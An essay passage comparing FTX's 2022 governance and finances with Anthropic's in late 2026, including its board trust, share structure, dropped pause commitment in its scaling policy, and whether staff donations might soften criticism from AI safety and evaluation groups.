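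FTX's failure led MacAskill to write in *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) that people should not treat "good people" at the top of a company as a substitute for good governance. He said this was "particularly on my mind when thinking about the future behaviour of AI companies", and that recent events had shown how hard it was to make governance a real check on power. He was probably thinking of OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days.

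| | FTX in 2022 | Anthropic in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Audited accounts, which reassured people wrongly | Audited accounts in a public filing, with more to follow |
| Who could overrule the founders | Nobody: no working board, risk department or chief financial officer | A trust that elects most of the board, with limits |
| Source of the money | Partly customers' deposits | The company's shares |
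| Personal ties to the field | Close, especially through the Future Fund | Close, through marriages, past jobs and EA |
| Standing in the field | Celebrated, with little public criticism | Respected by many and openly criticised by others |
| Do recipients judge the donor? | No | Some do, as their main job |

Anthropic is much safer financially than FTX was. It does not hold deposits that it has promised to keep separate, so the crime at FTX has no close equivalent there. International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and $3.9 billion in cash from operations. The headline loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from an accounting rule that counted a rise in the company's own value as a cost. Kaufman pointed out that even if the AI boom ended, no bankruptcy estate would have grounds to reclaim donations from shares that employees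 had earned honestly. Gifts from the Public Benefit Fund could be a little more exposed to such claims, since Anthropic owns the fund, but only if the company made the gifts while insolvent. In June, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, against revenue of $35 billion in the year to September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If AI revenue grew much more slowly than Anthropic expects, its shares could lose most of their value without any wrongdoing, and the charities would then lose most of the promised money.

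Anthropic's governance is harder to judge. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The founders jointly control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. thezvi thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees get special votes on such questions almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This may well favour staff who care about the mission, but they also work for the founders.

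Donating shares doesn't always mean giving up the votes attached to them. Dario Amodei can vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), though these are a tiny fraction of the total.

The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Because the trust controls most of the board seats, Anthropic can use an exemption from the stock exchange's usual rules, and it has put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). All this is far more than FTX had. Someone should have asked Bankman-Fried in 2021 who could overrule him, and Anthropic has an answer to that question. But thezvi calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees who are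 good at spotting missing money or a reckless executive may not be the right people to decide that a model is too dangerous to train.

None of the Future Fund's grantees had the job of judging FTX, but METR's purpose is to assess whether models like Anthropic's are dangerous. If donations made such a group slightly more lenient, that would be harmful even if nobody at Anthropic behaved badly.

### When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

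Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

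Safety organisations might be expected to speak up about this kind of decision, but the timing was awkward. In the same month, Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of their shares, the first sale of its kind at the company. Organisations hoping for donations had just learned that these staff could soon have cash to give.

Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stops alone hands the lead to less careful ones. Transformer reports that Karnofsky argued for getting companies to take more of the safety measures that don't slow them down. In September Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, but thezvi reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to only one part of this on its own, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The new policy recommends that companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and calls for reviewers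 with no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do such reviews. Nobody at the FTX Foundation is known to have raised its conflicts of interest so plainly before the collapse.

Some critics saw his defence of the policy as motivated reasoning. One EA Forum commenter expected donors from the AI industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Albert Meyer's colleagues had used almost the same words against him over New Era. The commenter also warned that groups taking the money could come to look like lobbyists for Anthropic's shareholders.

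Dependence on the field's funders did not silence everyone. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, covered the February change under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses* and later published a long article on Anthropic's donations. thezvi, who judges grant applications for SFF, wrote in the autumn that Anthropic was playing down both the danger of its technology and what it would sacrifice for safety. But both write for readers who expect criticism. There seems to be no published list of which research and evaluation groups criticised the change, which kept quiet and who funded them, so nobody can yet say whether the quiet groups had the most to gain.

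Even a complete list would settle little, because a difference between so few groups could arise by chance. Suppose ten groups expected money from Anthropic's staff and ten did not, and that three of the first ten and six of the others criticised the change. If the nine critics were scattered at random among the twenty groups, three or fewer would be among the first ten nearly one time in five.

Silence also has innocent explanations. A group that tests models may avoid commenting on any company's policies so that it keeps its access to all of them. Others may have agreed with Anthropic that a lone pause would achieve nothing. Favourable opinions may also attract donations, since Anthropic's employees are likely to give to groups that already think well of the company. A fairer test would compare how the same groups respond when Anthropic weakens a promise and when a rival whose staff give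 them no money weakens a similar one. If they repeatedly criticised the rival and excused Anthropic, that would be much stronger evidence that donations influenced them, though some might sincerely trust Anthropic more.

The February change was also an easy case because Anthropic published its new policy, so anyone could object to it without relying on a source or accusing anybody of lying. The people who left Alameda in 2018 had to complain privately to Bankman-Fried's friends about his honesty. An organisation that freely criticises a published policy might still not know what to do if an Anthropic employee came to it with a complaint like theirs.
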